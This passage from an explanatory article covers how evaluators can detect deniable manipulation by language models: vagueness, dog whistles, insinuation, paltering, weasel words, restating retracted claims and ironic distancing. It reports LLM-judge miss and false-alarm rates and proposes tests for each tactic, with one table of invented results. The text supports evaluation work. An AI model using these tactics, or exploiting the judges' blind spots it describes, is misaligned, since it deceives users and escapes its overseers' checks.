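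Simple classifiers trained on these answers did well until the topic changed, because they had mostly learned to recognise the topic. The researchers then tried ten language models as judges. When given a definition of the behaviour to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases on average and wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers. When asked only whether an answer contained any manipulation, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. Given the same question, o3 missed 52% but wrongly flagged only 3%, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and wrongly flagged 66%.

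The judges did badly on vagueness, which these averages don't show. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the share of vague answers the judge missed, and the second is the share of clean answers it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Given the definition of vagueness | Given all ten definitions | Given no definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% / 0.5% | 41% / 8% | 96% / 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% / 0% | 97% / 2% | 99.5% / 0% |
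| o3 | 51% / 0% | 75% / 4% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% / 0.5% | not tested | 12% / 29% |

Without a definition, three of these four judges almost never treated vagueness as manipulation. They may have interpreted the answers correctly but not counted caution as manipulation, since people expect a chatbot to be cautious. Whatever the reason, an audit using only the question "Is this manipulative?" would miss nearly all of this vagueness. Giving the judge a list of everything to look for helped GPT-4.1 considerably but barely helped GPT-5.4, the newer model.

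People also find the definition of vagueness hard to apply. When three AI security researchers labelled a sample of 40 answers, their agreement on vagueness was only moderate (0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.97 for invented consensus. Their majority verdict still matched the intended label every time. But the models had instructions to be evasive, and the judges saw one answer at a time. Subtler vagueness, spread over a long conversation, would presumably be harder to catch.

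### How many flags are right

Even a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Let *t* be the share of real cases that the judge catches, *f* the share of clean outputs that it wrongly flags, and *π* the prevalence, which is the share of all outputs that really contain the behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

precision = *tπ* / [*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

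GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases when it had the right definition, so *t* is 0.88, and *f* is 0.10. The table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs.

| Prevalence | Real cases | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,400 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 440 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 100 | 88 | 990 | 8% |

Deniable rhetoric could appear in far fewer than 1% of responses. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. If deniable rhetoric appeared in 0.01% of responses, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

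GPT-4.1's figures for vagueness alone look better. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, so 61% of its flags would be right at a prevalence of 1%. But the false-alarm rate comes from one wrong flag among 205 clean answers. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%, in which case only 22% of flags would be right. The clean answers were ordinary replies on other topics, so few of them probably needed much hedging. Before trusting a judge, an evaluator should measure its false alarms on honest hedges about disputed questions, where false alarms are likely to be most common.

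### Comparing rates

A single flagged answer proves little. It may be a false alarm, and even a real hint doesn't show whether the model hints to everyone or only when hinting is useful. A difference in flag rates between two sets of answers is much better evidence, even when the judge is often wrong.

Suppose a model hints in 1% of its answers to friendly readers and 5% of its answers to hostile ones. A judge with GPT-4.1's average error rates would flag 10.8% of the first set and 13.9% of the second. With 200 answers in each set, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 in each, it is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator could then conclude that the model hints more to hostile readers, even though about two thirds of the flags in the second set would be wrong.

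The same error rates let the evaluator estimate the true prevalence:

*π* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For the second set this is (0.139 − 0.10) / 0.78, or 5%. But the comparison holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both sets. If hostile readers make the model more polite, and the judge mistakes politeness for hinting, the gap will appear even if the model never hints. To check for this, people should label a random sample from each set, including answers the judge did not flag, without knowing which set each answer came from.

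Evaluators also need to vary the wording of their requests. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination, they worded the request for a neutral text in ten different ways and measured where each resulting text fell between the model's own arguments for and against. Differences within these groups of ten accounted for 88% of the variation, far more than the model, language and topic together. That share stayed the same when the researchers turned off the randomness in how models choose words, so the differences came from the wording of the request. An evaluator who repeats a single request many times may therefore get results that apply mostly to that request.

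### A test for each tactic

No study appears to have tried the following designs in full on a model's unprompted answers, so they are proposals.

For dog whistles, the evaluator could show the same text to people who know the code and people who don't, and ask both groups who it is about. Asking whether it has a hidden meaning would encourage them to find one. If the regulars of Dan's forum say "the families with the food stalls" and outsiders say "holidaymakers", the text works as a dog whistle for the regulars. But the regulars might react that way to any mention of tourists, so the evaluator should also show them unlabelled leaflets from the tourist board of a distant town, mixed in with the chatbot's text. If 70% of the regulars see the families in the chatbot's parking advice and 65% see them in the leaflets, the effect comes almost entirely from the readers. If only 10% see them in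 the leaflets, something in the chatbot's wording is responsible.

If real insiders are hard to recruit, evaluators could instead use two copies of a language model, one with forum posts in its prompt and one without. De Kock and colleagues found that adding example posts made models catch more in-group words but also flag more ordinary ones. The copy with forum posts would probably make the same mistake, which would make the leaflets even more important.

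To test for insinuation, an evaluator could ask for a reference for a colleague, give the model notes saying that he is often late, and vary who the model is told will read it. Readers would then report both what the reference states and what they think it suggests. The main innocent explanation for a hint is tact, and varying the audience can distinguish tact from deniability. The colleague's mother might be hurt by plain criticism but is unlikely to dispute it formally, whereas his lawyer won't be hurt but may well dispute it. A model that hints for the mother is being tactful, while one that is plain with her and hints only for the lawyer is behaving as if it wanted deniability. The evaluator should also run a version that leaves the lateness out of the notes, to measure how often readers find hints that aren't there.

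Paltering leaves readers with a false belief, so the evaluator should measure what they believe. Suppose a model writes an advertisement for a bicycle from a list of facts, one of which is that the brakes fail in the rain. The evaluator then asks readers whether the brakes work in all weathers. If every sentence is true but most readers say yes, the advertisement may have misled them. But many people would assume that any bicycle's brakes work in the rain, so a second group should answer the same question after seeing only the make and price. Only the difference between the two groups' answers is evidence that the advertisement misled readers. The model might also have left out the fault to save space, which the evaluator can check by seeing whether it omits equally important favourable facts just as often.

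Evaluators can test for weasel words by checking whether a model's hedging depends on the evidence or on what the user wants to hear. They supply clear evidence in one version of a question and mixed evidence in another, and in half of the conversations they state which answer the user hopes for. An honest model hedges more when the evidence is mixed, whatever the user wants. If the model hedges mainly when a clear answer would disappoint the user, it is probably avoiding the claim. Evaluators can then ask "Who says so?" to see whether the model can name a source for phrases like "many experts".

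Testing for retraction and restatement requires a longer conversation. The model makes a false claim, and a user objects with good evidence. After several turns about something else, the evaluator asks for a piece of writing where the claim could naturally come up, such as a newsletter item about the Christmas lights. The model counts as restating the claim even if it only takes the claim for granted. The table shows invented results that would suggest the model is using Dan's tactic.

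| What happened earlier | Claim returns while the first user is present | Claim returns after the first user leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The user objected and the model withdrew the claim | 10% | 45% |
| Nobody objected | 60% | 60% |

If the top row showed 45% in both columns, the model would more likely have forgotten its retraction. The evaluator can check this by copying the conversation up to the newsletter request and asking the model, in the copy, what it conceded earlier. Another version of the test should pair a true claim with a bad objection, since a model that returns to a true claim has done nothing wrong.

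The test for ironic distancing compares the remarks that readers take as jokes with the remarks that the model later describes as jokes. Readers who see only the original remarks mark which ones are jokes. The evaluator then objects to every remark and counts how often the model replies that it was joking. These replies help identify the jokes if the model gives them for about 80% of the remarks that readers marked and 5% of the others, but they are almost useless for this if the figures are 42% and 40%.

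Evaluators can also copy the conversation and give each copy a different user reply. In one, the user says, "Good point, did you mean that?" In the other, the user calls the remark offensive and asks the same question. If the model stands by the remark in the first copy and calls it a joke in the second, it is changing its account to suit the user. It may only be agreeing with each user, so the evaluator should also try a user who is offended and says that jokes make it worse. A model that was only being agreeable would probably not tell that user it was joking.

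### Political balance and the choice of judge

AI companies already test whether their models treat political sides alike. Anthropic gives a model paired prompts, and a grader compares the two answers. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company also looks at how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it, but still included political even-handedness in a June 2026 system card, along with a section on election integrity.

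OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation that, according to Fox News' *'Capitalism at its best'*, scores five things, including whether a model covers only one side of an issue, presents political opinions as its own, or mirrors and amplifies a user's tone. The tone measure would be relevant to Grok's posts of July 2025.

None of these tests measures deniability directly. A model that insinuated things about both parties equally often could pass all of them. The closest published test is in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They gave models matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge then compared each pair of answers using a list of 38 techniques,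 including selective caveats and uneven scrutiny. The paper describes each technique as "individually defensible" and says the bias shows only in aggregate.

In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, and criticized particular practices instead. On a scale where 100% means the rhetoric was the same for both sides, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47.4%. A low score doesn't always mean bias, because two subjects can differ in ways that justify different answers. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, but Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

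A model can get a good score for balance by hedging everything. To prevent this, Phan and colleagues added a second score for how helpful the answers are. They call it Helpfulness Consistency, but it averages helpfulness across all answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score the same as one that half-helped both. An evaluator measuring consistency should report helpfulness for each side separately.

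Judges differ in how strictly they grade even-handedness. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges grade the same pairs of answers, one rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and another 97.2%, though the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side did better on them. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. That mistake would be serious in a search for evasive answers.

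Evaluators could also ask ordinary users. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But users can't report codes they don't know, as the online workers' scores on dog whistles suggest. Judges who know a code may see it even in ordinary uses of the same words, as in DogBench. Evaluators could therefore use both kinds of judge and include some examples they already know to be ordinary uses.

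The choice of codes can bias the results before judging begins. A test built on Mendelsohn's glossary, which has many racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, would be of little use for evaluating a model that favoured left-wing codes. An evaluator could ask people on each side to nominate the other side's codes, then keep only those that members of the group said to use them recognise as their own. The two lists needn't be equally long, since one side may use more codes. Publishing results for each term would let readers see whether a few disputed terms account for the overall result.

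False alarms can also be more common for some communities' language than for others'. Sasse and colleagues warn that their system may wrongly flag language from minority communities, and that it could expose codes that protect activists. Evaluators should therefore report false-alarm rates for each dialect and community as well as overall. Otherwise, they could mistake a minority community's harmless slang, picked up by a chatbot, for deniable rhetoric.
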